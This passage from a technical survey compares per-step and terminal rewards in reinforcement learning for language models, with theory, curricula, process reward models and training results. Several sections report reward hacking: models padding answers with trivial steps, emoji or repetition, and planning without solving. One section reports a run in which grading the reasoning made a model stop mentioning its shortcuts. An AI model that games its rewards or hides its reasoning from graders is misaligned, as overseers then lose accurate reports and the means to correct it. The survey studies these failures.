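$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\, a\cdot v - b) + a\cdot v + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a\cdot v\big].$$

The threshold $b$ is set so that the first term is positive only for $a = v$. Each reward depends on how close $a$ is to $v$, so about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough in $d$ dimensions when the rewards are seen separately. In the total, the two $a\cdot v$ terms cancel, which leaves 2/3 for every direction except $v$. Any algorithm that sees only the total therefore needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$. The exact cancellation is artificial, but the example proves that the total reward can lack information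 that the per-step rewards contain.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a setting closer to language models. A model writes $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, each prompt has one correct response, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. On prompts the model solves with probability $\alpha$ before this training, a variant of policy gradient with a terminal reward needs on the order of $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$ graded responses to reach error $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms and the margin that separates correct tokens from wrong ones. On prompts the model almost never solves before this training, it needs on the order of $k^N$ graded responses in the worst case, and a lower bound shows that no other algorithm can avoid this.

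Checking every token reduces the number of tries from $k^N$ to $Nk$. Besides adding rewards, this method retries each token until the check accepts it and continues from there, so the learner must be able to query the grader while writing.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call their barrier computational, whereas the result of Jia and colleagues is statistical. Even a learner that has inferred the reward function from data may have to evaluate exponentially many responses to find a good one. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) similarly finds that, for a linear model, learning from few graded responses doesn't require coverage by the base model, but that a lack of coverage puts a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm in its framework. A computational barrier still matters for reinforcement learning on language models, because generating the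 responses takes much of the compute.

### When the grader answers only yes or no

The form of the feedback matters as well as its frequency. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and gives feedback once per segment. If the feedback is the segment's total reward plus noise, the number of segments hardly affects the regret. This result assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and it agrees with the polynomial results above.

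If the feedback is a random yes or no, whose probability is an S-shaped function of the segment's total, the regret contains the factor

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\Big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. A matching lower bound shows that the factor is unavoidable. Over a long segment the total can be so high or so low that the answer is almost always the same, and then it carries little information. With 50 steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor is about 72 billion for one segment and 12 for ten. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) had found the same contrast in environments small enough to list every state.

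The size of the effect depends on the reward scale. If the total reward for an episode can't exceed 1, so that $r_{\max} = 1/50$, the factor is only 1.6 even with a single segment. A final-answer checker also gives a yes or no, but it doesn't follow this S-shaped rule, so the formula doesn't apply directly.

### A curriculum as a substitute

Another way to build coverage is to start with shorter tasks. Motwani and colleagues make long problems by chaining short ones, so that each answer becomes a number in the next problem. In one example, the first answer is a babysitter's pay, \$10, which is used to set the price of a wallet at \$100. The buyer is \$5 short, so the last problem is to find how many pages a year someone writes if they send a 5-page letter to two friends twice a week. Only the final answer, 1,040, earns a reward. Training starts with single problems, then moves to chains of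 two, three and so on.

In theory, this curriculum needs the same order of samples as per-step rewards. When the chain ends at step $k$, no later step can affect the reward, and the earlier steps are already reliable. For example, if each of the first 25 of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and each of the rest 80%, step 26 needs about 340 trajectories for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Ending the chain at step 26 reduces this to 0.3, compared with 1.5 for per-step rewards. With the constant baseline that Motwani and colleagues use, the curriculum needs batch sizes proportional to $H$, as per-step rewards do.

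The curriculum experiments used Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct and chained GSM8K problems. Each stage had 200 updates, and each update used 16 attempts at one chain. The three alternatives to the curriculum had the same computing budget. The table shows accuracy in percent by chain length.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems only | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
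| All lengths mixed | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Chains of five only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Curriculum up to 2 | 85.92 | 56.22 | 28.57 | 12.06 | 6.25 |
| Curriculum up to 3 | 84.91 | 56.22 | 37.76 | 15.55 | 8.63 |
| Curriculum up to 4 | 85.48 | 57.05 | 40.14 | 18.23 | 9.23 |
| Curriculum up to 5 | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

Training on chains of five failed, which fits the theory. At the initial success rate, reaching a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 takes about 27 attempts, but each update uses only 16. If all chains were equally hard, 56% of the groups would contain no success.

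Most of the improvement on chains of five came from the stages with shorter chains. Dividing the accuracy at each chain length by the accuracy on chains one problem shorter gives a rough success rate for the last problem when the earlier ones were right. The stage with two problems raised this rate from the untrained model's 0.42 to 0.65 for the second problem, and the next stage raised it from 0.51 to 0.67 for the third. The last two stages raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45 for the fourth problem and from 0.51 to 0.52 for the fifth. The percentages for chains of five are consistent with a test set of 336 problems. If so, the final stage added two correct answers and the whole curriculum added 21.

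The collapse with mixed lengths is harder to explain, because the theory predicts slower learning, not a model that gets worse. It predicts that training on mixed lengths takes about $H$ times as long as the curriculum, here five times, because only some of the updates concern the step that is ready to improve.

Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 5.10% to 10.52%, while standard training on single problems raised it only to 6.88%. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, the curriculum model solved more than the original model even when both had 128 attempts. Training on single problems gave no such advantage. A terminal reward can thus teach a model to solve problems it couldn't previously solve by sampling, if easier tasks lead up to the harder ones. The lower bound from Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu is for a worst case,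 and chained problems are far from that case because practice on short chains improves performance on longer ones.

### What each method needs

A curriculum needs shorter versions of the task, each with an answer that a checker can verify. These versions must exercise the same skills as the opening steps of the full task, and the model must not forget those skills later. A curriculum also needs a rule for when to lengthen the chain. In the theory, this happens once a step reaches its target reliability, while the experiment used stages of fixed duration. Long examples can be relatively scarce. In a separate run with chains of up to four problems, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem chains and added single problems instead. Accuracy at length four was 16.1%, compared with 16.6% without the change, but training took 24% more tokens.

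Per-step rewards work on the original problem and simultaneously train every step the model can reach, but they require a grader that can judge unfinished work. A curriculum of shorter tasks only requires grading final answers. It also avoids giving partial credit, since partial credit can change which policy is best.

However, the chained problems don't show that a curriculum needs less information than per-step rewards do. Building a chain requires the answer to every problem in it, and those answers could also have provided exact per-step rewards. All the alternatives in the table used terminal rewards, so the predicted match between the two methods is untested. A mathematical proof or a large programming project may have neither a natural series of shorter versions nor a list of correct intermediate results, and the choice then depends on which is easier to create.

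## What a per-step reward measures, and how it goes wrong

A per-step reward needs a grader that can judge unfinished work. Depending on the grader, a high score can mean that the step is correct, that the solution is in a promising state after it, or that the step made success more likely. These meanings rarely conflict on the chain, because a correct step always helps and an error always makes the attempt fail. They can conflict in real solutions, which also contain correct steps that don't help and mistakes that the model later fixes.

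### Correctness, value and progress

The earlier pizza problem has two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each. A model restates the question, computes 2 × 16 = 30, corrects this to 32, and adds the small pizzas to get 48. Suppose the model computes 32 correctly on the first try two times in three, corrects the error one time in four when it makes it, and finishes correctly 80% of the time once it has 32. Its chance of success is then 0.6 at the start and 0.2 just after the error.

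| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the question | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2. 2 × 16 = 30 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 3. Corrects 30 to 32 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 4. 32 + 2 × 8 = 48 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Value is the chance of finishing correctly after the step. Progress is the change in that chance, which is the step's advantage. Only the progress score shows that the restatement achieved nothing. The rule that stops giving reward at the first error would score the steps 1, 0, 0, 0.

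Reward-to-go adds up the step scores. A direct solution that computes 32 and then 48 totals 2 for correctness and 1.8 for value, so both sums are higher for the roundabout solution, even though it contains a mistake. Summed progress is 0.4 for both solutions, because the terms cancel as in potential-based shaping. Progress scores therefore reduce noise only if training credits each step with only its own progress.

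### Human labels and sampled continuations

The most direct way to get step scores is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), labellers marked each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They used "neutral" for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but poor suggestions. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The supervision stops at the first incorrect step, so a model trained on it gets no examples of credit for repairing a mistake.

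Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. They scored each solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct, so an extra step could never raise the score. They did not use the model for reinforcement learning, which normally adds the step scores, so that an extra step can raise the total.

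Human labels are expensive, so much later work estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling. The model writes $N$ continuations from the partial solution, and the fraction that reach the correct answer estimates its value $V$. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, point out that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The estimate is therefore unbiased with variance $V(1-V)/N$, and no other unbiased estimate from the same $N$ results has lower variance.

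When the true value is 0.6, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard deviation of 0.17. Progress is the difference between two such estimates, so it is noisier. The restatement's true progress is 0, but its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.24, which is more than the true progress of the final step. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 would take 192 continuations before the step and 192 after it.

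Sun and colleagues reduce the noise without generating more text. The value of a state is the average value of the states that can follow it, so the estimate for the next step also estimates the current value. Their method, ComMCS, mixes the two:

$$\hat V = c\,\hat V_n + (1-c)\,\hat V_{n+1}.$$

After the restatement in the pizza solution, the current step's estimate has a variance of 0.030. The next step's estimate has a variance of 0.100, because it also depends on whether the model gets the large pizzas right. The best mix of the two, with $c = 0.77$, has a variance of 0.023, about what 10 continuations would give. Sun and colleagues find a similar saving in simulations. In practice they have to approximate the best $c$, since it depends on the unknown true values.

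They used the resulting scorers to choose among 32 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 25.8% with one base model for the scorer and stayed at 29.0% with another. The method suits value scores better than progress scores, because a mixed estimate already contains part of the next step's value. Subtracting the estimate from that value therefore shrinks the measured progress, here by 23%. A trained scorer can undo this shrinkage only by averaging over many possible next steps.

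Sampling can also produce labels that appear to measure a step's correctness but measure its value. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. If the pizza model wrote the continuations, its mistake would pass this test 83% of the time, because each continuation would have a 0.2 chance of reaching the right answer. The mistake would pass even more often if a stronger model, which repairs more errors, wrote them.

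### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure progress with a second policy $\mu$, which they call the prover. The score for step $h$ is

$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}),$$

the prover's chance of finishing correctly from the solution with the step, minus its chance without it. If $\pi$ is the model in training, the update multiplies each step's score function by

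$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s_h, a_h),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. The second term contains only the step's own progress, whereas the theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns advantages summed to the end.

The prover's value would be a poor substitute for its progress as a per-step reward. A capable prover succeeds from almost any step, even one that only restates the question, so every restatement gets a value near 1. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on such values, the models learned to rephrase the question instead of solving it.

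They also argue against using the model as its own prover, because its advantage differs from $Q^\pi$ only by a function of the state, so the average gradient points in the same direction as with outcome rewards alone. Exact advantages would still remove the noise from later steps, as a perfect critic does. In practice, though, a weak model's values are nearly zero everywhere, so a few continuations aren't enough to distinguish a good step from a bad one.

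A prover that makes several attempts can tell them apart. If the model succeeds with probability $V$, the best of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-V)^K$, given a checker that recognizes the correct answer. The table shows how this changes the gap in value between a right step and a wrong one. The pizza model has values of 0.8 and 0.2 after the two steps, and the weak model has values of 0.02 and 0.

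| Prover | Gap, pizza model | Gap, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Best of 4 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Best of 32 | 0.0008 | 0.48 |

More attempts make the right step easier to identify with the weak model. But the best of 32 attempts by the pizza model almost always succeeds even after the mistake, so its progress scores are useless.

Setlur and colleagues turn this into a condition on good provers. For a small, idealized update with exact advantages, they prove that the average gain in the model's value is at least proportional to

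$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The variance term is large if the prover distinguishes between the steps that the model takes. The alignment term is negative if the prover favours steps that hurt the model, such as a clever substitution that only the prover can finish. The condition doesn't require the prover to be better than the model. When the model's success probability is on the order of $1/K$, moving to a best-of-$K$ prover raises the variance term by a factor on the order of $K^2$, while the alignment term worsens by a factor of at most order $K$.

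In a toy task, a policy had to write a response containing a hidden sequence of tokens. With progress scores from a suitable prover, it learned the task perfectly in under 1,000 iterations, compared with more than 10,000 with the outcome reward alone. Provers that were much weaker or much stronger gave no benefit.

Setlur and colleagues then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Adding progress scores raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training in a sixth of the reinforcement learning iterations. That comparison excludes the continuations used to train the scorer, which took additional computation. The smaller model was the better prover for both models. Each model in training outperformed its prover within a few updates, but the fixed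 scorer continued to help.

These gains are consistent with the noise analysis, but progress scores may also help by changing what the model explores. An outcome reward discourages every step of a failed attempt, including good steps that a progress score can still encourage. The model trained with progress scores was also more likely to produce at least one correct answer in many samples. With 64 or more samples per problem, the model trained only on outcome rewards did worse on this measure than the model before reinforcement learning.

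### How errors add up

Suppose a scorer gives every step 0.05 too much. With 50 steps left, the reward-to-go is 2.5 too high, more than the whole terminal reward of 1. Like the uninformative grader's reward, this error is harmless if every attempt has the same number of steps, but it favours longer solutions if the model's output determines when an attempt ends. Scoring every step too low by a constant amount favours shorter solutions.

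Random errors in the per-step scores add variance. If the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per step, their sum over 50 steps has a standard deviation of 2.1. Crediting each step only with its own score keeps the standard deviation at 0.3, and larger batches reduce the noise further.

A trained scorer's errors, though, are random only in the sense that they vary from one text to another. The same text gets the same score every time, so more samples don't average the error away. They give the model more chances to find phrases that the scorer overrates, and training makes those phrases more common. This is reward hacking, where the model gets reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

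Gao and colleagues observed this directly when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with the sum of a process reward model's scores plus 5 points for a correct answer. A true but trivial step scored about 0.95, so six of them earned more than a correct answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", and then single words and emoji. The later steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but 39 steps at 0.13 still add up to more than 5 points. The response's total score was 146.42.

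Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2% within one pass over the training data, whereas it rose to 30.6% with the reward for correct answers alone. Normalizing the step scores only delayed the decline. Even with a fixed penalty per step or division by the number of steps, a solution in constructed examples could still increase its reward by repeating its last sentence often enough.

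### Clipping, differencing and taking the minimum

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero, so the reward is $\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$, which is negative only for steps that score below the threshold. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one, $r_k - r_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets zero. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores but replaces their sum with their minimum.

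The table applies these rules to a four-step solution. A good step scores 0.9, and the incorrect attempt has one step that scores 0.1. Padding adds ten restatements after the first step, each scoring 0.95. A correct answer earns 5 points, and $\eta$ is 0.8.

| Attempt | Sum | Clip | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Correct, padded | 18.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
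| Incorrect | 2.8 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Incorrect, padded | 12.3 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, the padded wrong answer beats the concise correct one. Under the other rules, padding earns nothing in total.

Delta's totals are slightly misleading, because training doesn't follow their gradient. The rewards from step $k$ onward sum to $r_k$ plus the reward for the answer, so each step gets credit for its own score but not for any other step's. This differs from the gradient of the total because reward-to-go assumes that a reward doesn't depend on later steps, and a Delta reward depends on the next step.

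A restatement therefore still earns 0.95 while the concluding step earns no step reward, so the model has a limited incentive to postpone the answer. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because a restatement then earns zero. This may be why the combination did best in Gao and colleagues' experiments, with 31.4% on MATH against 30.3% for Clip and 30.7% for Delta. The corrections made the step scores safe to use, but the scores added little. Across six models, the combination changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone.

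Cheng and colleagues report larger gains from the minimum. If $w$ is the worst-scoring step of $n$, their reward-to-go is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

In one experiment, a process reward model trained on PRM800K supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the return was the sum of the per-step rewards, training collapsed at update 25. The reward model gave low scores to incorrect solution steps but high scores to the planning steps before them, so Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before this training.

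Training with the minimum reached an average accuracy of 49.3% without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3% for a reward based only on correct answers. On MATH-500, training with the minimum needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Adding an answer check on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but 4.5 of the 5 points gained over the answer-only reward came from one small benchmark, AMC23. With two other base models, the same combination gained 2.7 and 3.8 points.

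In theory, taking the minimum should lose most of what per-step rewards gain on a long chain. If correct steps score 1 and wrong ones −1, the minimum is 1 when every step is correct and −1 otherwise, which is a terminal reward on a different scale. The first step of the 50-step chain would again need about 70,000 trajectories to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The speed-up that Cheng and colleagues found probably has other causes. Their graded scores distinguish between failed attempts, and successes were not rare because the untrained model already solved 71.8% of MATH-500.

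Taking the minimum also reverses the problem with length. An extra step can never raise the minimum and may lower it, so a noisy scorer favours short solutions. If scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.5 for one step but 0.09 for ten.

Training on process scores alone eventually drifted toward empty answers and phrases such as "Happy Birthday". In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, the drift began at update 270. The accuracy they report comes from the best checkpoint. They attribute the drift to the scorer, which reads from left to right and so gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. The answer check on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

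The choice of baseline caused a different failure. One version subtracted the group's average step reward from each step's reward before summing, which creates the same length bias as pooled token rewards. The model learned to write its whole response as a single step.

Checking final answers can also fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct, and accuracy collapsed within five updates. A filter that gave these responses no reward helped little, because the model began to produce forms of repetition that the filter didn't detect.

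### Penalizing what the reasoning admits

Scoring the text of a model's reasoning can also make the model harder to oversee. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run in which the grader could see the written reasoning, so training acted on it directly. The run was separate from Google's production models.

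Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

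A progress score depends on whether continuations from a step reach an accepted answer, so a step that openly describes a shortcut scores the same as a silent one with the same effect. The score therefore doesn't discourage the model from disclosing shortcuts. Correctness scores are riskier because a grader that reads the text may mark down the sentence in which the model admits the shortcut. But progress scores don't prevent shortcuts, because a step toward a shortcut counts as progress if the final check accepts it.

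## What training runs on language models show

According to the noise analysis, the advantage of per-step rewards over a terminal reward should grow as tasks get longer and successes get rarer, and should disappear when the step scores are unrelated to the final result. Several groups have trained the same model on the same problems with each kind of reward, so these predictions can be checked. The most direct check comes from Fu and colleagues, who lengthened the task while keeping the training settings fixed.

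### Progressive point matching

Their method, progressive point matching, rewards each segment of an attempt for the new intermediate results it reaches from a reference solution. A language model lists these results, called reasoning points, and works out how they depend on one another. Two different proofs of the same lemma count as reaching the same point.

One of their synthetic problems, without its many irrelevant sentences about owls, koalas and kangaroos, comes down to this: Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles, and Beverly Forest has 4 more than that. How many adult animals live in Beverly Forest? The reference solution has four points:

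1. Pine Ridge has 4 eagles.
2. Beverly Forest has 8 eagles.
3. Beverly Forest has 8 adult animals in total.
4. The final answer, in the required format, is 8.

After each segment, a judge model reads the attempt from the beginning to find new points. An attempt that establishes point 1, spends a segment on kangaroos and then establishes points 2 and 3 gets rewards of 1, 0 and 2 for its three segments. Because point 2 depends on point 1, an attempt that goes straight to the 8 eagles gets credit for both. A correct final answer gets credit for all four points, however the attempt reached it.

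Fu and colleagues add the terminal reward to every segment's reward and subtract a group mean, as in GRPO. A segment therefore gets credit for its own progress and for the final answer, but not for progress in later segments.

The method depends on the judge's counts, so they tested whether those counts track the chance of success. They gave the model varying amounts of the reference solution, from none to all of it, let it continue, and compared the judge's count with how often the model succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.86 with the judge's final prompt and 0.77 with a standard grading prompt.

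### Longer tasks under the same settings

In the Multi-Countdown task, each turn gives the model four numbers and a target, such as making 82 from 20, 32, 59 and 75 (59 − 20 − 32 + 75 = 82). The $n$ puzzles are independent, but the model gets the terminal reward only if it solves all of them. In the matrix task, each turn asks for one operation, such as a rotation or a reflection, on the result of the previous turn. An error in one turn makes all later results wrong, as on the chain.

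Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the matrices, with 512 tokens per turn. On both tasks, rewarding each turn for its own progress worked better than the terminal reward, and the margin widened as $n$ grew, faster for the independent puzzles than for the matrices. This matches their graph theorem, in which the signal-to-noise ratio for turn-level credit improves with length when subproblems are independent and stays constant on a chain.

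These tasks are the most favorable test of the theory because they consist of clearly separated subproblems with known answers, much like the model behind the theorem. Ordinary reasoning doesn't divide into clearly separated subproblems.

### When the steps are not marked out

GSM-Infinite generates word problems like the one about eagles. The length $n$ is the number of operations between the given facts and the answer, and 60% of the relations in each problem are distractions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method on 400 million tokens and cut each attempt into four segments. The table shows success rates in percent.

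| Training | $n = 8$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Terminal reward | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Points, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Points, credited by segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |
| Correctness of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

On the short problems, segment-level credit does no better than the terminal reward. The benefit grows from 8 operations to 16, where segment-level credit reaches five times the success rate. At 24 operations the ratio falls to about two, perhaps because no method got far on the longest problems within the token budget.

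The two rows for points use the same reference solutions and the same judge, so comparing them isolates the effect of crediting segments. At 16 operations, most of the gain comes from partial credit alone. At 24 operations, partial credit for the whole attempt does no better than the terminal reward, and all of the gain comes from crediting segments.

Rewarding correctness halved the success rate on short problems. The judge in this version checked whether each segment was logically consistent, without seeing the rest of the attempt. A segment that correctly works out the number of kangaroos would score well even if the answer doesn't depend on that number. However, this version differs from point matching in several ways. The missing context may account for some of the drop, because a segment from the middle of a solution may use variables defined in parts the judge didn't see.

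The rarity of correct answers doesn't fully explain why the terminal reward failed at 16 and 24 operations. The untrained model scored 5.6% at both lengths, so an update of 128 attempts would contain about seven successes. If each operation failed independently, a success rate of 13.4% at 8 operations would imply only 1.8% at 16 and 0.2% at 24. The higher observed rate suggests that many of the model's correct answers were lucky guesses at small whole numbers. A terminal reward reinforces a guess as strongly as a sound derivation, so the useful signal was probably much rarer than the success rate implies.

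Several details of the method mattered as much as the reward itself. Partial credit fails at 24 operations without the terminal reward, as described in the section on shaping. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, was almost as harmful, lowering success from 19.1% to 7.1%. One likely reason is that the division erases the size of a difference. If one attempt in a group of 16 differs from the rest, its scaled advantage is 3.9 whether it gained one point or solved the whole problem. A judge's error about one point can then count as much as a success. Cutting each attempt into quarters of its own length lowered success to 14.8%, and including attempts that ran out of tokens in training lowered it to 17.1%.

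### Starting from almost no successes

Fu and colleagues also compared rewards on the 382 competition-style problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had never solved in 16 tries. Here they used the partial credit without the terminal reward. The table shows results at 16,000 tokens after training at 4,000.

| Training | Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
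| Terminal reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Correctness of each segment | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Start of the reference solution in half of the prompts | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points, only in the reference order | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points, without full credit for shortcuts | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Points | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Only about 0.2% of attempts contributed to an update with the terminal reward, compared with about 95% with points. Requiring the points in the reference order removed the benefit, so the model was not simply learning to copy the solution. Full credit for shortcuts made less difference than the theory suggests. After training at 8,000 tokens, success was 3.9% with full credit and 4.1% without it. The test appears to use the training problems with a larger token limit, so some of the gain may not carry over to new problems.

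On problems within the model's reach, points had a much smaller advantage. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a broader set of mathematics problems, where it initially succeeded 15.6% of the time. Points raised this to 25.8%, and the terminal reward raised it to 20.3%. On held-out problems from the same source, points scored 45.9% and the terminal reward 44.1%. On the 2025 AIME, the terminal reward did better, scoring 56.0% to points' 53.5%.

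Dense rewards don't always help a model that never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested methods with dense rewards, better credit assignment and incentives for varied answers on a graph-search task. None improved a starting model that never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set allowed the model to learn without any change to the algorithm, much as the curriculum of Motwani and colleagues did. Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available, so a faulty implementation could account for some of the failures.

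The noise analysis explains how both results can be true. If a method estimates step scores from the model's own continuations and none of them succeed, every step scores zero and the scores add nothing to the terminal reward. Points from a reference solution are still informative because someone else has already solved the problem.

Agents face the same difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs from SWE-bench, with a single reward for about ten turns of shell commands. After 146 updates, the average reward was 0.18, down from 0.20 at update 16. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, so most of the reward must have come from attempts that passed none. The run had become stable, but the model could not fix any new bugs. There was no matching run with per-turn rewards, and the training set of about 280 bugs may also have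 been too small.

### Step rewards learned from final answers

Other methods avoid using reference solutions, which are often unavailable. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath* included a version of GRPO in which a process reward model scores every step. The method subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group, divides by their standard deviation, and sums the results from the current step to the end. This sum is a reward-to-go, but subtracting the mean before summing creates the length bias described in the section on baselines.

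Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which learns its step rewards from final answers alone. Its reward for a token is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi_\phi$ is a copy that serves as the reward model. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that the sum of these rewards over a response predicts whether its answer is correct. The reward model keeps learning from new responses as the policy changes. With a fixed one, accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones fell during training.

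PRIME sums the process rewards from each token onward and adds the terminal reward, with a leave-one-out baseline for each part. For the process rewards, it subtracts the average from every token's reward before summing, which creates the same length bias.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on mathematics and programming problems, with four responses per prompt. The starting model averaged 28.8% on seven benchmarks. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for the same leave-one-out method with only a terminal reward. PRIME reached the terminal-reward run's training score in 40% as many updates, but each update took 28% longer, so it was about twice as fast in wall-clock time. PRIME still led by 3.7% when both runs continued to 800 updates, so it improved final accuracy as well as speed. Single checkpoints are a rough guide, though,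 because PRIME averaged 36.8% after 80 updates and 36.5% after 160, before the rise at 240.

It is doubtful that the step rewards caused this gain by reducing noise. Let $S$ be the sum of the process rewards over a whole response, $v_t$ their sum before token $t$, and $R$ the terminal reward. Cui and colleagues compared two ways of using the same reward model:

- As a baseline, it gives token $t$ the advantage $R - v_t$.
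- As a source of step rewards, it gives $R + (S - v_t)$, because the rewards from $t$ onward add up to $S - v_t$.

The second did much better, and they concluded that process reward models work better as rewards than as value functions. But the two advantages differ only by $S$, which is the same for every token in the response. The step rewards telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so within a response they act as a baseline. This leaves a learned score for the complete response, which can separate a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one, as a terminal reward of 0 or 1 can't. Adding $S$ to the terminal reward without any step rewards would show how much of the gain comes from that score.

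### A reward from the policy itself

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* introduces SPRO, which drops the separate reward model and uses the policy in place of $\pi_\phi$. A token's reward is therefore $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To compute the advantage of token $t$, SPRO sums these rewards through $t$, subtracts the group's average sum at the same position, and adds the usual GRPO advantage.

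This is the opposite of a reward-to-go, since it keeps the past and drops the future. The history before token $t$ already fixes the past rewards, so they contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Only the current token's reward remains, and its average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[z_t\,\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \,\Big|\, s_t\Big] = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big).$$

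The right-hand side is the direction that moves the policy away from the starting model. Many training methods penalize this movement, but SPRO's process reward encourages it and so amplifies the changes that the terminal reward has already produced. Suppose the starting model chose between two words with equal probability and training has raised the probability of one to 60%. SPRO raises it further, whether or not the change was an improvement.

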